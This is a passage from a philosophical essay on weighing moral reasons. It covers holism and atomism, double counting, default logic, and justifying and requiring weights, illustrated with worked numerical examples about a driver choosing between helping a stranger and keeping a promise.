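Matching the weights still fails when two circumstances cancel the same reason. If Ben extorted the promise and later released Ana from it, counting each as an argument worth 20 gives 60 + 20 + 20 − 35 = +65. The right answer is still +45, because the promise's weight of 20 can be removed only once.

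The raw count can be right by luck. Removing the promise changes the count from 1 − 3 = −2 to 1 − 2 = −1. Keeping the promise and counting the threat as a reason for the lift also gives −1 (2 − 3). But if one bystander says "Ben threatened her" and another says "she didn't promise freely", the count becomes 3 − 3 = 0. The second remark raises the count by one, even though the first was already enough to cancel the promise.

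Sometimes a disabler is also a reason. Going to Ben's would reward blackmail, and perhaps that is itself a reason for Ana not to go. If this reason weighs 8, it also belongs on the list, and the total is 60 + 8 − 10 − 5 = +53. So someone has to check whether each accepted argument supports an action, changes the force of another argument, or does both.

### Could the circumstances be part of the reason?

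An atomist can also reach +45 by saying that the original reason was that Ana promised *freely*. If Ben extorted the promise, she didn't promise freely, so there was no such reason to weigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls reasons that include such conditions "whole" reasons, and notes the worry that if they include a lot of detail, the same reason may hardly ever occur twice.

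Dancy argues that these descriptions keep growing. We would have to add that Ana hadn't promised to do something immoral, and so on. He thinks the result is more like a guarantee that there is a reason than a reason itself. The fact that Ben made no threats doesn't itself count in favour of carrying his boxes. Dancy also suspects that a complete description would have to include nearly everything about the situation. Berker replies in a handout that it is hard to think of more than three or four relevant conditions in any of Dancy's cases.

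For scoring, atomism and holism differ mainly in how much one has to write down. Suppose four circumstances, each either present or absent, affect how much a stranger's need matters. An atomist has to list all 2⁴ = 16 versions of the need, with a weight for each. A holist can record one default weight and four adjustments, but only if the adjustments don't affect one another. If being the only person around matters less when the stranger is to blame, the holist has to record that too.

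### Bert and Ernie

Reasons can also seem to weaken each other. Tucker describes a case in which an action that benefits only Bert or only Ernie has a weight of 10 in its favour. An action that benefits both has a weight of 18 rather than 20, the sum of the separate weights, because each further benefit adds less.

Unlike heat and rain, the two benefits are plausibly fundamental reasons, and they don't overlap, because Bert's pleasure isn't part of Ernie's. So Tucker says that each benefit attenuates the other. When both men benefit, each benefit weighs 9, for a total of 18. This requires what he calls inclusive holism, the view that the same fact can be both a reason and a modifier. Tucker points out that Dancy himself uses changes of context to explain away some apparent counterexamples to adding values.

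Bader objects that inclusive holism could make the dispute between atomists and holists empty, because some moral theories would then fit both views. In the case of Bert and Ernie, for example, an atomist could leave each benefit at 10 and count the fact that both men would benefit as a third reason, with a weight of 2 *against* the action. The total is then 10 + 10 − 2 = 18, and the atomist's description always gives the same total as the holist's. Wedgwood similarly suggests that some interactions between reasons introduce new reasons.

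Tucker replies that even if two descriptions fit, one may be a better account of what matters, as in the example of the man and his wife. Here too, 9 + 9 seems the better description, because it would be strange to object to an action for helping both men. But this is a judgement about what people should care about, and we can't reach it from the totals.

The case also brings back Drai's worry that we can always choose adjustments that make addition work, because we get the two 9s by dividing the 18 we were supposed to explain. But if adjustments have to work the same way across many cases, as Tucker says, we need a general rule, and we can then check what it implies for larger groups. Here are two rules that fit Bert and Ernie. Under rule A, each benefit loses 1 unit for every other person who benefits. Under rule B, each further person adds 80% of what the previous person added, and the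 total is divided equally among everyone's benefits.

| People who benefit | Total on rule A | Total on rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| 3 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 10 + 8 + 6.4 = 24.4 |
| 6 | 5 × 6 = 30 | 36.9 |
| 10 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 44.6 |

Rule A implies that there is no more reason to help ten people than to help one, which is absurd. Rule B avoids this, but its total can never reach 50, so it implies that the stranger's treatment, with a weight of 60, matters more than a benefit like Bert's for each of a million people. Only some philosophers would accept that. So someone can always save addition in a single case, but a rule that saves it in many cases may well have implications that count against the rule.

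### Horty's rules with exceptions

John Horty's default logic handles these changes without using numerical weights. Tucker says that Horty developed it partly to vindicate holism. A default is a rule that holds normally but can have exceptions. Ana's choice might involve these:

- **D1:** if a stranger needs a lift to hospital, give the lift.
- **D2:** if you promised to help a friend, go and help.
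- **D3:** if your friend extorted the promise, set D2 aside.

D1 ranks above D2. The facts trigger a rule when its "if" part is true, and that part is then a reason for what the rule recommends. A triggered rule defeats a lower-ranked one if the two recommend incompatible things. In the original case, the facts trigger both rules, so D1 defeats D2 and Ana should give the lift. Her promise is outweighed, but it is still a reason to go to Ben's. If Ben extorted the promise, D3 sets D2 aside before the facts can trigger it, so the promise is disabled rather than outweighed and is no reason at all.

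Since some rules can affect others, Horty defines an acceptable outcome as a stable set of rules. A set is stable if, once the conclusions of all its rules are accepted, it contains exactly the rules that are triggered, undefeated and consistent with those conclusions. There can be more than one stable set. If Ana has made equally important promises to two friends and can keep only one, there is a stable set for keeping each promise.

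Rules can also affect the ranking itself. For example, "If nobody else can help, rank D1 above D2" acts as an amplifier. But the ranking gives only an order, so it has no equivalent of +45 and doesn't show when several small reasons together outweigh a large one. For the $25 toll bridge, we would need another rule about seeing the film *and* eating at the restaurant, ranked above the rule about the toll. This avoids assuming that weights add, but somebody has to rank every combination that matters.

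### Can anyone write down all the exceptions?

Horty's three rules can be stated in a few lines, yet they make the promise a reason in one situation and not in another. So holism alone doesn't show that there are no general moral rules. Kant may also have combined holism with a general rule. On one reading, he thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action if the action is consistent with the categorical imperative, and doesn't count at all otherwise.

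Particularists go further and hold that no finite set of principles can state how reasons depend on circumstances. Dancy concedes that holism is logically compatible with general principles, but says any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". In *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), McKeever and Ridge observe that combining holism with particularism suggests that an enormous range of considerations can be reasons. If so, nobody could list in advance everything to be scored.

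Tucker thinks particularism is incompatible with the idea of weight. Physical weight changes from place to place, but it depends on a limited number of things, and once those are fixed, so is the weight. He thinks a reason's weight must be stable in the same way.

Berker argues that particularists can't explain what a reason is. They hold that there is no finite formula for which facts are reasons, or for how reasons combine to make an action right or wrong. He compares this to a changed version of Newton's physics. In Newton's version, the pull of one body on another depends only on their masses and the distance between them, and the separate pulls add up. If each pull also depended on every other body, and nobody could state either how it did or how the pulls combined, it would be hard to say what "the pull of this body" meant.

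One definition Dancy considers is that a reason for an action is a fact that would make the action right if nothing else were relevant. This implies atomism, because a fact that would settle the matter on its own in one situation would do so in all of them, making it a reason in every situation. Dancy rejects this definition too. He compares it to judging a footballer's contribution to a win by asking what would have happened with no other players on the pitch.

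Another definition is that a reason for an action is something whose removal would make the action less right. Dancy thinks this fails too. You might do something for a friend partly because of the friendship, even though doing the same thing for someone who isn't a friend would be better still. In that case, removing the friendship would give you more reason to act.

The remaining definitions say that a reason counts in favour of the action, or of its being right. For this to make sense, Berker argues, a reason for an action must always push the total up, and a reason against it must always push the total down. He calls a rule for combining reasons quasi-additive if it meets this requirement. Write r₁ and r₂ for two reasons, with negative numbers for reasons against. Suppose r₂ is −5, and we then add a second reason against, r₁ = −3:

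| Rule | Total before adding r₁ | Total after adding r₁ |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ + r₂ | −5 | −8 |
| r₁³ + r₂ | −5 | −32 |
| r₁² + r₂ | −5 | +4 |
| r₁ × r₂ | 0 | +15 |

Adding and cubing both lower the total, as they should. Squaring and multiplying raise it, so r₁ strengthens the case for the action even though it is supposedly a reason against it. Berker points out that most possible rules are not quasi-additive. He asks how particularists can know that the true rule is one of the few quasi-additive ones if they think nobody can write it down.

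Berker suggests that particularists might do better to stop citing individual reasons and say that the whole situation makes an action right or wrong. But they would then lose their main argument, which starts from how individual reasons work, and there would be no reasons left to tally.

### Lechler's defence of particularism

Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that particularists don't need to know the whole rule. Perhaps we should sometimes add the weights as they are and sometimes double the weights of the reasons against before adding, and there is no finite way to specify when each method applies. Both methods are quasi-additive, so someone who knows which one applies in a given case can tell what each reason contributes there. And if reasons have counted in the right direction in every case so far, particularists have some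 evidence that they always do.

Berker had anticipated part of this reply, pointing out that a rule that applies different quasi-additive rules in different cases need not itself be quasi-additive. Suppose we normally add the weights, but subtract 500 from the total whenever the first reason has a weight of exactly 10. That reason then lowers the total by 490, even though it favours the action. Lechler answers that particularists can avoid such rules and allow only changes such as doubling.

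Dancy seems to reject Berker's requirement altogether. He says that reasons on the same side can work against each other, and his example is the joke about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. Lechler thinks this is a poor example because small portions aren't a reason to stay away if the food is terrible.

She offers a better one. You are deciding whether to go to a bar with live music, which you like, when you learn that the musicians are bad. You then learn that they play folk, which you don't much like, but you also mind bad playing less when it is folk. She gives no numbers, but suppose the live music weighs 5 in favour of going, the bad playing 8 against and the folk 1 against. Suppose also that the folk reduces the weight of the bad playing to 5:

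- before you learn that it is folk: 5 − 8 = −3
- after you learn that it is folk: 5 − 5 − 1 = −1

The folk music is a reason against going, yet learning about it makes the case for going stronger. Lechler distinguishes its direct contribution, −1, from its indirect contribution, which reduces the weight of the bad playing by 3. She argues that it makes sense to call something a reason against an action as long as its *direct* contribution counts against the action. Someone who just added the folk music to the list of cons would get 5 − 8 − 1 = −4 and think the case for going had become weaker.

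Tucker could accept this example, since one fact is again both a reason and an attenuator. But Lechler thinks Dancy would still reject a procedure that first fixes all the weights and then adds them. On Dancy's view, people take in one consideration at a time, and each may change both the balance and the weights they gave to earlier ones. People may well think this way, but that doesn't show that the two stages are wrong as an account of what makes an action right, because Ana can learn about the wrist and the threat in either order and should reach the same final weights.

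Lechler's reply may save the particularists' idea of a reason, but it doesn't give them a way to score actions. In Ana's original case, simple addition gives 60 − 35 = +25, while doubling the reasons against gives 60 − 70 = −10. Both methods count the same facts for and against the lift, but the first implies that she should give it and the second that she shouldn't. If no finite rule determines which method to use, nobody can write a scoring procedure that gets every such case right.

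## When do two reasons count as one?

Even when every weight is right, a score will be wrong if it counts the same reason twice. Suppose three people object to Ana's lift. One says that she promised to help Ben, another that she gave him her word, and a third that she told him she would definitely come. If each remark goes on the list with a weight of 20, the reasons against the lift come to (3 × 20) + 10 + 5 = 75, and the score falls from +25 to 60 − 75 = −15. The total now comes out in favour of leaving the stranger at the roadside, although all three remarks describe the same promise.

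Those three remarks make the same argument in different words, but remarks with different meanings can also lead us to count the same weight twice. Suppose a bystander points out that the hospital has an X-ray machine. That is a reason for the lift, but only because the machine will help doctors treat the wrist, and the treatment is already on the list. If we list this derivative reason alongside its source and give it a weight of 15, the score rises to +40.

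Fundamental reasons can overlap too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons not to shoot someone: it would cause pain, and it would cause severe pain. Neither is more fundamental, so crossing out derivative reasons would leave both on the list. In Ana's case, suppose that 40 of the stranger's 60 units are for sparing him severe pain and 20 are for a better chance that his wrist heals properly. If someone adds "it would spare him pain" with a weight of 25, the score rises to +50. But those 25 units are already in the 40, because sparing him severe pain includes sparing him pain.

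Sometimes two reasons overlap in only part of their weight. Breaking a promise, for example, may be wrong partly because it leaves the other person worse off. If 5 of the 10 units for Ben's burden are already counted in the promise's 20, the reasons against the lift total 20 + 10 − 5 + 5 = 30, and the score is +30.

| What the list repeats | Score with the repetition | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
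| The promise, in three wordings | −15 | +25 |
| The X-ray machine, beside the treatment | +40 | +25 |
| Pain, beside severe pain | +50 | +25 |
| Half of Ben's burden, inside the promise | +25 | +30 |

It isn't always obvious which row a remark belongs in. "Ben is counting on her" may be a fourth wording of the promise, since people normally count on promises. But if Ben turned down other offers of help because of what Ana said, the remark may add something that the 20 leaves out.

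### Subtracting the shared weight

Tucker accepts that reasons can overlap and says we should add only their "non-redundant" weight. He compares this to weighing the top 60% of a phone and the bottom 60%. If the phone weighs 200 grams and its weight is evenly spread, each part weighs 120 grams. Adding them gives 240 grams because it counts the middle 20% twice. Subtracting that section's 40 grams gives the correct total of 200.

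The general rule for two reasons, A and B, is

weight of A and B together = w(A) + w(B) − w(A∩B)

where w(A∩B) is the weight they share. Mathematicians call this inclusion-exclusion, and the same rule gives the probability that at least one of two events happens. For three reasons it becomes

w(A) + w(B) + w(C) − w(A∩B) − w(A∩C) − w(B∩C) + w(A∩B∩C)

The last term adds back the weight that all three share, because the earlier terms add it three times and subtract it three times. With the three wordings of Ana's promise, every term is 20, so the total is 60 − 60 + 20 = 20.

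The corrections soon become unmanageable. Four reasons on one side can overlap in 11 ways (six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four), and ten reasons can overlap in 1,013. It is usually easier to rewrite the list so that nothing overlaps. Ana could give "I would break my word" a weight of 15, which excludes the harm to Ben, and give "Ben carries the boxes alone" its full 10. Tucker adds that there needn't be only one correct list. We can enter A, B and the combination of A and B as three reasons, as long as we subtract whatever we count more than once.

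Some reasons may not be neatly separable. According to Tucker, Sher (2018) raises this possibility and addresses it with a formal model of how weights combine when reasons are logically related. Tucker instead subtracts the shared weight, a method that doesn't depend on the details of any one model.

A smaller total than expected doesn't prove that reasons overlap. The benefits to Bert and Ernie together weighed 18 instead of 20, as if they shared 2 units, but Tucker explained this by saying that each benefit makes the other weigh less. The arithmetic is the same either way, so we have to decide between the explanations by thinking about what the reasons are.

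### Which reasons carry the weight?

Barry Maguire and Justin Snedegar would rather not weigh redundant reasons at all. They imagine giving a treat to a dog called Pearl. The treat would make her happy, make her very happy, make a sentient creature happy, and make a sentient creature happy on a Tuesday. Each of these facts is a reason to give it to her. But if her cholesterol is a slightly stronger reason not to, all four facts together can't outweigh it.

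They explain this by saying that only one of the facts is "load-bearing", meaning it supplies the weight. The others are reasons only because of their relation to it. The load-bearing fact might be that the treat would make Pearl happy, though a simple utilitarian might say it is that the treat would make a sentient creature happy.

If we treat the stranger's pain in the same way, "it would spare him pain" and "it would spare him severe pain" can't both be basic reasons. Tucker instead treats both as basic and subtracts the overlap. Either method gives a total of 40. But if "it would spare him pain" is the only basic reason, we have to let the severity of the pain raise its weight from the 25 units that ordinary pain would have to 40.

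Nair also wants to add only non-derivative reasons. For example, if he has promised to meet Mark for lunch in town, and the train is the only way there, his reason to take the train comes from his reason to meet Mark. But if he would enjoy a film and has also promised to see it, he has two reasons to see it, and their weights add. Nair leaves open whether derivative reasons are real reasons that don't add or aren't reasons at all, but they stay out of the sum either way.

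Maguire and Snedegar also point out the opposite mistake of counting a fact only once when it matters in two ways. Suppose you could buy doughnuts at a shop, and both you and your mother would like one. That single fact supports going for your sake and for hers. If she rings to say she doesn't want one, it still supports going for your sake. In Ana's case, the fact that she won't be at Ben's matters both because she would be breaking a promise and because Ben would be left with the boxes. Counting that fact only once would leave out one of these considerations.

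### Adding up values instead of facts

Wedgwood avoids many of these problems by adding up values rather than the facts we call reasons. The three remarks about Ana's promise all concern fidelity, so together they count only once and contribute 20 units. The remarks about Ronnie and the dancing likewise count only once.

But values can also overlap. Fidelity, loyalty and friendship all seem to favour helping Ben, and it is hard to say how much they overlap. Wedgwood's framework also allows the view that every desired end has its own value. On that view, someone who wants Pearl to be happy and also wants some dog or other to be happy has two ends, each with its own value. Giving Pearl a treat would satisfy both, but they don't seem to have twice as much reason to give it to her.

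Wedgwood's weighted sum doesn't prevent this kind of repetition, though it does show when repetition is harmless. Suppose someone lists fidelity twice, as "fidelity" and "keeping one's word". If the lift falls short by the same amount m on both, the total is

α₁m + α₂m = (α₁ + α₂)m

If fidelity deserves a weight of 20 and appears as two entries, weights of 15 and 5 or of 12 and 8 both give the right total. Listing it twice is therefore harmless if someone sets the two weights together so that they add up to 20, but it inflates the total if they weigh each entry separately and give 20 to both.

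### Combining reasons into a larger one

Campbell Brown's *The Composition of Reasons* (2013) offers another approach. Brown thinks that reasons combine by forming a larger reason, in the way that wheels and a handlebar form part of a bicycle. The combined weight of the smaller reasons is just the weight of the larger one. Since combining anything with itself leaves it unchanged, Brown writes

x + x = x

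where "+" means combining things, not adding numbers. Three copies of Ana's promise therefore make one promise, with a weight of 20. Similarly, pain is already part of severe pain, so combining the two gives severe pain, with a weight of 40. There is nothing to subtract.

This also answers an objection from Jonathan Dancy, who denies that there are overall reasons. The three facts against the lift make a case with a weight of 35. If that case is a reason, it seems we should add it to the list and get 70, then add the new, stronger case, and so on forever. Brown replies that the case is just the three facts combined, so adding it to them changes nothing. Similarly, a computer weighs no more than all its parts together.

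Brown also distinguishes what a reason weighs in isolation from the difference it makes to a larger whole, and warns against confusing them. A similar distinction applies to the entries on a list. Ana's promise contributes 20 units if it is the only entry, but only 15 if Ben's burden is already listed. Ben's burden contributes 10 by itself and 5 after the promise. The right total is 25, which is the full weight of one entry plus the difference made by the other (20 + 5 or 10 + 15). Adding the two full weights gives 30, which is too high, and adding the two differences gives 20, which is too low.

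Brown's approach prevents double counting, but it doesn't give the weight of the larger reason. Brown denies that we can always find that weight by adding up what the parts would weigh in isolation. Milk might improve coffee and spoil whisky, for example, so "contains milk" has no fixed weight to add. Brown thinks that what we ought to do ultimately depends on the weights of the largest reasons. But Ana's four facts can form 15 combinations, and people make lists of pros and cons because they find it hard to judge the whole situation at once.

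Schwarz, in *On Brown on the composition of value*, objects that we do have views about particular pros and cons, not just about complete outcomes. If all you ultimately want is to be rich and to be famous, Schwarz thinks being rich has value for you in itself, and so does being famous, but being either rich or famous does not. If he is right, two reasons can imply the same thing without sharing any weight. For example, "The stranger is in pain" and "Ben is in pain" both imply that someone is in pain, but helping one of them does nothing for the other.

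### Does "it is good" add anything?

People often end a list of reasons for an action by saying that it would be a good thing to do. If the list already includes the facts that make the action good, it is doubtful whether this adds anything. Philosophers who accept the "buck-passing" account of value disagree about this. On that account, roughly, for something to be good is just for it to have properties that give us reasons to favour it.

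T. M. Scanlon, who proposed the account, concluded that goodness itself is never a reason. Derek Parfit disagreed. He thought that a medicine's being the best is a reason to take it, but a derivative one with no force of its own. He said it would be odd to claim that we have three reasons to take a medicine: that it is the safest, the most effective and the best. In *The Buck Passing Account of Value*, Stratton-Lake (2017) understands Mark Schroeder's view to be that goodness can be an extra reason that adds no weight.

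Stratton-Lake argues that Parfit has to count goodness as a further reason, because the fact that a medicine is good is different from the fact that it reduces fever. If this further reason weighs nothing, he says, it is like a cause with no power to cause anything. If it has weight, it should add to the total, but everyone agrees that it doesn't.

Parfit might say that goodness inherits its weight from the facts that make the medicine good. Stratton-Lake replies that if weight moves to goodness from the fact that the medicine reduces fever, that fact has none left. If the weight is copied instead, both facts should have full weight, and the total should go up. He concludes that Parfit should give up the claim that goodness is a reason, at least when we know what makes the thing good.

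Tucker's comparison with a phone and its processor suggests how a reason could have weight without adding any. The processor has weight, but the weight of the whole phone already includes it. Perhaps "this medicine is good" has weight in a similar way, as part of what we already know when we know that the medicine reduces fever and that this is a reason to take it. Maguire and Snedegar take a similar view, allowing a reason to have weight without having *separate* weight. Scanlon can still say that goodness isn't a reason, but Stratton-Lake's two options, no weight and additional weight, are no longer the only ones.

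Schroeder instead holds that, strictly speaking, only sets of reasons have weight, and that a set's weight is the weight it is correct to place on it in deliberation. Adding goodness to a set doesn't make it correct to place more weight on the set. Stratton-Lake objects that when a judge rules strong evidence inadmissible, the jury shouldn't give it any weight in deliberation, even though it is still a strong reason to believe that the accused is guilty.

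He does allow that goodness can be a reason for someone who doesn't know what makes a thing good. Muddy tyre tracks leading to a garage are a reason to think that someone is at home, because they suggest that the car is there. Once you have looked through the window and seen the car, the tracks tell you nothing more:

P(someone is home | car and tracks) = P(someone is home | car)

Suppose a passing doctor tells Ana that a trip to hospital would do the stranger good. If her list of reasons already includes everything the doctor has in mind, the remark should add nothing to the total. If she has no idea why the trip would help, the remark can stand in for the reasons she doesn't know. If she knows about the pain but not about a possible nerve injury, the remark partly overlaps with her list.

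### Can anyone find the overlaps without a moral theory?

Some repetitions are easy to find. Anyone who understands English can tell that "she promised" and "she gave her word" are the same argument, and software can find many such pairs. Derivative reasons often take only a little more thought to spot. People with very different moral views can agree that if the hospital had an X-ray machine but refused to treat the stranger, the machine would be no reason to drive there.

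They may not agree about the promise. A utilitarian may think it matters only because breaking it makes things worse for Ben. If carrying the boxes is the only thing that does so, the promise is then a derivative reason and adds nothing to his burden. Ross thought that promises matter in themselves, which leaves open whether their weight also includes some of the harm of breaking them. The same four facts therefore give different scores:

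| Relation between the promise and Ben's burden | Total against the lift | Score if treatment weighs 60 | Score if treatment weighs 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share nothing | 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 | +25 | −7 |
| They share 5 units | 20 + 10 − 5 + 5 = 30 | +30 | −2 |
| The promise includes all of the burden | 20 + 5 = 25 | +35 | +3 |
| The promise matters only because of the burden | 10 + 5 = 15 | +45 | +13 |

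The lift has a positive score on every view if the wrist is broken. For a milder injury, the score could be positive or negative depending on how much the two reasons overlap, which is a disputed question in moral theory.

Maguire and Snedegar consider whether general principles could identify the load-bearing reasons. Suppose one principle is that preventing the suffering of a sentient being is a load-bearing reason. If pressing a button gives Bill two equally effective vaccines against the same disease, this principle correctly yields one reason, because both vaccines count only as ways of preventing his suffering. But if the button gives one vaccine to Bill and the other to Bob, the principle still yields only one reason, although there are now two people to protect.

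We could say instead that preventing *each individual's* suffering is a separate reason. That handles Bill and Bob, but if Bill gets vaccines against two different diseases, it wrongly counts them as one reason, even though each protects him from something the other doesn't. We could then also count different kinds of suffering separately. But if the principles become too detailed, they will again count the two vaccines against one disease as separate reasons.

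Maguire and Snedegar are optimistic about finding suitable principles, and they think it is reasonable to use our intuitions about overlap to choose them. That seems a fair way to develop a moral theory, but we can't rely on principles chosen this way to settle cases where people's intuitions about overlap conflict. Tucker likewise leaves it to moral theories to determine which reasons are basic.

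One could also judge case by case, without a theory, whether two reasons are independent. Nair finds this unsatisfying because something should explain why the film and the restaurant together justify paying the toll. A person making a list may not need that explanation, as long as everyone who uses the list makes the same judgements.

### What happens when people split a consideration

People may avoid the most obvious repetitions without any theory. Maguire and Snedegar expect that someone who likes red things wouldn't list both "red" and "bright red" as reasons to buy something. But people seem to find it harder to keep the total weight the same when they divide one consideration into several distinct parts.

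Splitting a consideration into parts doesn't make it more important, so the parts together should have the same weight as the whole. But people tend to give a consideration more weight when it is listed as several items instead of one.

One possible explanation is that people start from equal weights and don't adjust them enough. Suppose Ana thinks the stranger's treatment deserves 80% of the weight and her promise 20%, but she writes down figures halfway between these and equal shares. With two items, the promise gets (20 + 50) ÷ 2 = 35%. If she divides the promise into "I would break my word" and "I would let Ben down", each deserving 10%, each gets (10 + 33.3) ÷ 2 = 21.7%, and together they get about 43%.

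Only the promise's description has changed, so its share of the weight shouldn't change. One precaution is to decide what the promise weighs before dividing it into parts. If Ana gives it 20 units and then divides them among its parts, the total stays at 20 however many parts she lists.

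## Does the highest total settle what one may do?

Suppose every weight in Ana's tally is right, nothing is counted twice, and the lift scores +25. Under a standard rule set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you may do something as long as no alternative has weightier reasons behind it. If only one option passes this test, you must choose it, so Ana must give the lift.

This seems right for Ana, who would lose only some fuel. But suppose you can save a child from a burning building only by getting severely burned. Most people think going in would be heroic, but that you may stay outside. Philosophers call such an act supererogatory, which means roughly that you may do it and that it is morally better than something else you may do.

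The simple rule leaves no room for such acts. If the rescue is better, the reasons for it presumably weigh more, so you must go in. If your reason to avoid the burns weighs more, you must stay outside, and going in is wrong. You may do either only if the weights are exactly equal, and then the rescue is no better than staying outside.

A small change would also break an exact tie, as when one of two reasons weighing 5 units each rises to 5.001. Yet if the child is holding a small dog, which you would also save, you still don't have to go in. Exact ties should also be rare, but people very often have several acceptable options, such as washing the dishes, exercising or reading.

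The rule applies to everyday spending as well as to burning buildings. Whenever you spend money on yourself, you could have used it to relieve the suffering of very poor people, so under the rule you must justify each purchase against that suffering. The philosopher Stephen White thinks this is too demanding. Others could accept the demand, say that staying outside the burning building is morally wrong, and look for some other sense in which you may do it. The case against the simple rule is therefore only as strong as the judgement that heroism is optional, which few people would give up.

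### Two weights for each reason

The philosopher Joshua Gert proposes that each reason has two weights. Its justifying weight is how good it is at making an action permissible, and its requiring weight is how good it is at making the alternatives impermissible. You may then do something as long as its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of each alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with invented numbers:

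| | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Save the child | 100 | 100 |
| Stay outside and avoid the burns | 500 | 5 |

You may save the child, because 100 is more than 5, and you may also stay outside, because 500 is more than 100. The dog raises the rescue's weights to 110, which changes neither result. If you could save the child without getting burned, you would have to go in, because you would have nothing to set against the 100.

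These comparisons don't show that the rescue is better. Daniel Muñoz adds that one option is better than another if it has more requiring weight, which puts the rescue ahead by 100 to 5. But Gert defines his two weights by their effect on what you may do, and it isn't obvious that either should also measure how good an action is. Robert Mullins ranks options by justifying weight instead, which on these numbers would put staying outside first. Several other philosophers give reasons a third weight just for ranking. With any of these additions, "you ought to" can mean that an action is the best of those you may do. Perhaps you ought to send your mother flowers on her birthday, although you are only required to send a card.

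A single weight for each reason isn't enough even if we relax the rule. Suppose you may do anything that has at least half as much weight behind it as the best option. If avoiding the burns weighs 60 and saving the child weighs 100, you may do either, though the rescue is better. Now suppose you would enjoy walking across hot coals, which would burn you just as badly, and the enjoyment weighs 20. That is less than half of 60, so the relaxed rule forbids the walk. But walking on the coals isn't morally wrong, even if it may be foolish. Your reason to avoid burns does much to excuse you from a rescue but little to oblige you to look after yourself, and one number can't represent both.

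Gert first drew the distinction between justifying and requiring for rationality, where it works in the opposite direction from morality. *Normativity of Reasons* (Suikkanen, 2004) describes Gert's main example. It would be rational to risk your life smuggling food and medicine through a war zone to save 40 children from starvation and illness. You could also save 40 children by giving $200 to charity, but Gert thinks that keeping the money might be selfish without being irrational. If each reason had only one strength, the children's need would be about as strong as your reason to stay alive, and so far stronger than your reason to keep $200. Keeping the money would then be irrational. Gert concludes that other people's needs can rationally justify a great deal while requiring very little.

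Suikkanen thinks other people's needs can require more than Gert allows. If someone is drowning and you could save them just by throwing a rope, refusing would suggest something had gone wrong with your mind, not merely that you were selfish. Gert can reply that other people's needs have some requiring strength, but much less than their justifying strength. Suikkanen also asks why any reason that can require an action can also justify it, if the two strengths are independent. Stipulating that requiring strength is never greater than justifying strength would describe the connection without explaining it.

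In *Brute Requirements*, Tenenbaum (2007) sees no independent justification for giving one reason two very different strengths. He also doubts Gert's comparison with morality. He says that if morality is almost entirely about our duties to others, it is no surprise that self-interest doesn't morally require anything. This is an objection to Gert's theory of rationality, but it makes the moral version easier to accept because it suggests why avoiding burns has so little requiring weight.

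His best-known objection is that giving each reason two weights would let people switch between options arbitrarily. Suppose a restaurant meal has a justifying weight of 50 and a requiring weight of 2, and feeding a hungry child has 8 of each. On Monday you give up the meal to feed one child. On Tuesday you refuse to give it up to feed five, although nothing else has changed. Monday's choice passes Gert's test because the child's justifying weight of 8 is more than the meal's requiring weight of 2. Tuesday's passes because the meal's justifying weight of 50 is more than the five children's combined requiring weight of 40. But something seems wrong with a person who makes both choices.

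Gert (2007), in *Reply to Tenenbaum*, distinguishes two kinds of irrationality. Objective irrationality mainly concerns the relative value of the things you are trading off, while subjective irrationality also depends on your motives and on what you know. So one can say that each choice about the meal is an acceptable trade-off, and that any fault lies in the state of mind behind the switch. The distinction seems reasonable, but it means that someone who scores actions one at a time could find nothing wrong on either day.

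### The café or the child

Another puzzle appears when there are more than two options. In a case from Frances Kamm, you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can save the child and be severely burned, go to the café, or stand and watch.

If your only options were to watch or to save the child, you would be allowed to watch. But once you can also keep your promise to have coffee, you are no longer allowed to watch. This is odd because the promise is a much weaker reason than the child's life. If your reason for watching is strong enough to justify not saving a life, it seems it should also justify breaking the promise.

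One answer is that a reason's weight depends on the alternative. Watching spares you the burns if you would otherwise go into the building. It doesn't spare you anything if you would otherwise go to the café, where you wouldn't get burned either. So avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 when we compare watching with the rescue, and 0 when we compare it with the café. If the promise has 25 units of each kind of weight, the comparisons are:

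| Option | Compared with | Justifying weight of the option | Requiring weight of the alternative | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | rescue | 500 | 100 | yes |
| Watch | café | 0 | 25 | no |
| Rescue | watch | 100 | 5 | yes |
| Rescue | café | 100 | 25 + 5 = 30 | yes |
| Café | watch | 25 | 0 | yes |
| Café | rescue | 25 + 500 = 525 | 100 | yes |

Since an option has to pass every comparison, you may save the child or go to the café, but you may not stand and watch.

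We could avoid saying that a reason changes its weight by counting the burns against the rescue. Watching and going to the café both avoid the burns, so they give us no reason to choose one over the other. Wedgwood's weighted sum of each option's shortfalls works similarly.

But neither description lets us give each option a fixed score and permit any option with the highest score. When you can only watch or save the child, you may do either, so the two must have the same score. When the café becomes available, you may still save the child, so the rescue must still have the highest score. Watching has the same score, so the rule wrongly permits watching too. Permitting every option that reaches a fixed minimum score doesn't help, because watching reached the minimum before the café was an option and its score hasn't changed. Anyone who accepts the judgements about Kamm's case must therefore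 consider the whole set of options before deciding what is permissible.

### When neither option is better

The simple rule has so much trouble with ties partly because it assumes that one weight must be greater than, less than or equal to another. Ruth Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, which she calls being "on a par". Two things on a par are comparable, but not precisely enough for one to be better or for them to be exactly equal.

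The usual test of whether two options are equal is to make one slightly better. Suppose you are choosing between a career as a clarinettist and a career as a lawyer, and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, paying the clarinettist an extra ten dollars would make the music career better. Yet the raise doesn't seem to make it better. So the careers weren't equal, and since neither was better, they must have been related in some other way.

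Philosophers use "incomparable" in different ways. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) call two things incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good, which includes things that are on a par. Chang would not call things on a par incomparable. In her thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (Chang 1997), she argued that valuable things are never incomparable, because there are more ways to compare them than people usually suppose.

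Parity makes the simple rule more flexible. Suppose the only way to save five people is to beat up an innocent man called Jerry. If the reasons on each side are on a par, neither is weightier, so you may respect Jerry's rights or save the five. You may still do either if there are six people to save, because a small improvement to one side usually leaves the two sides on a par. This would explain why people so often have a choice.

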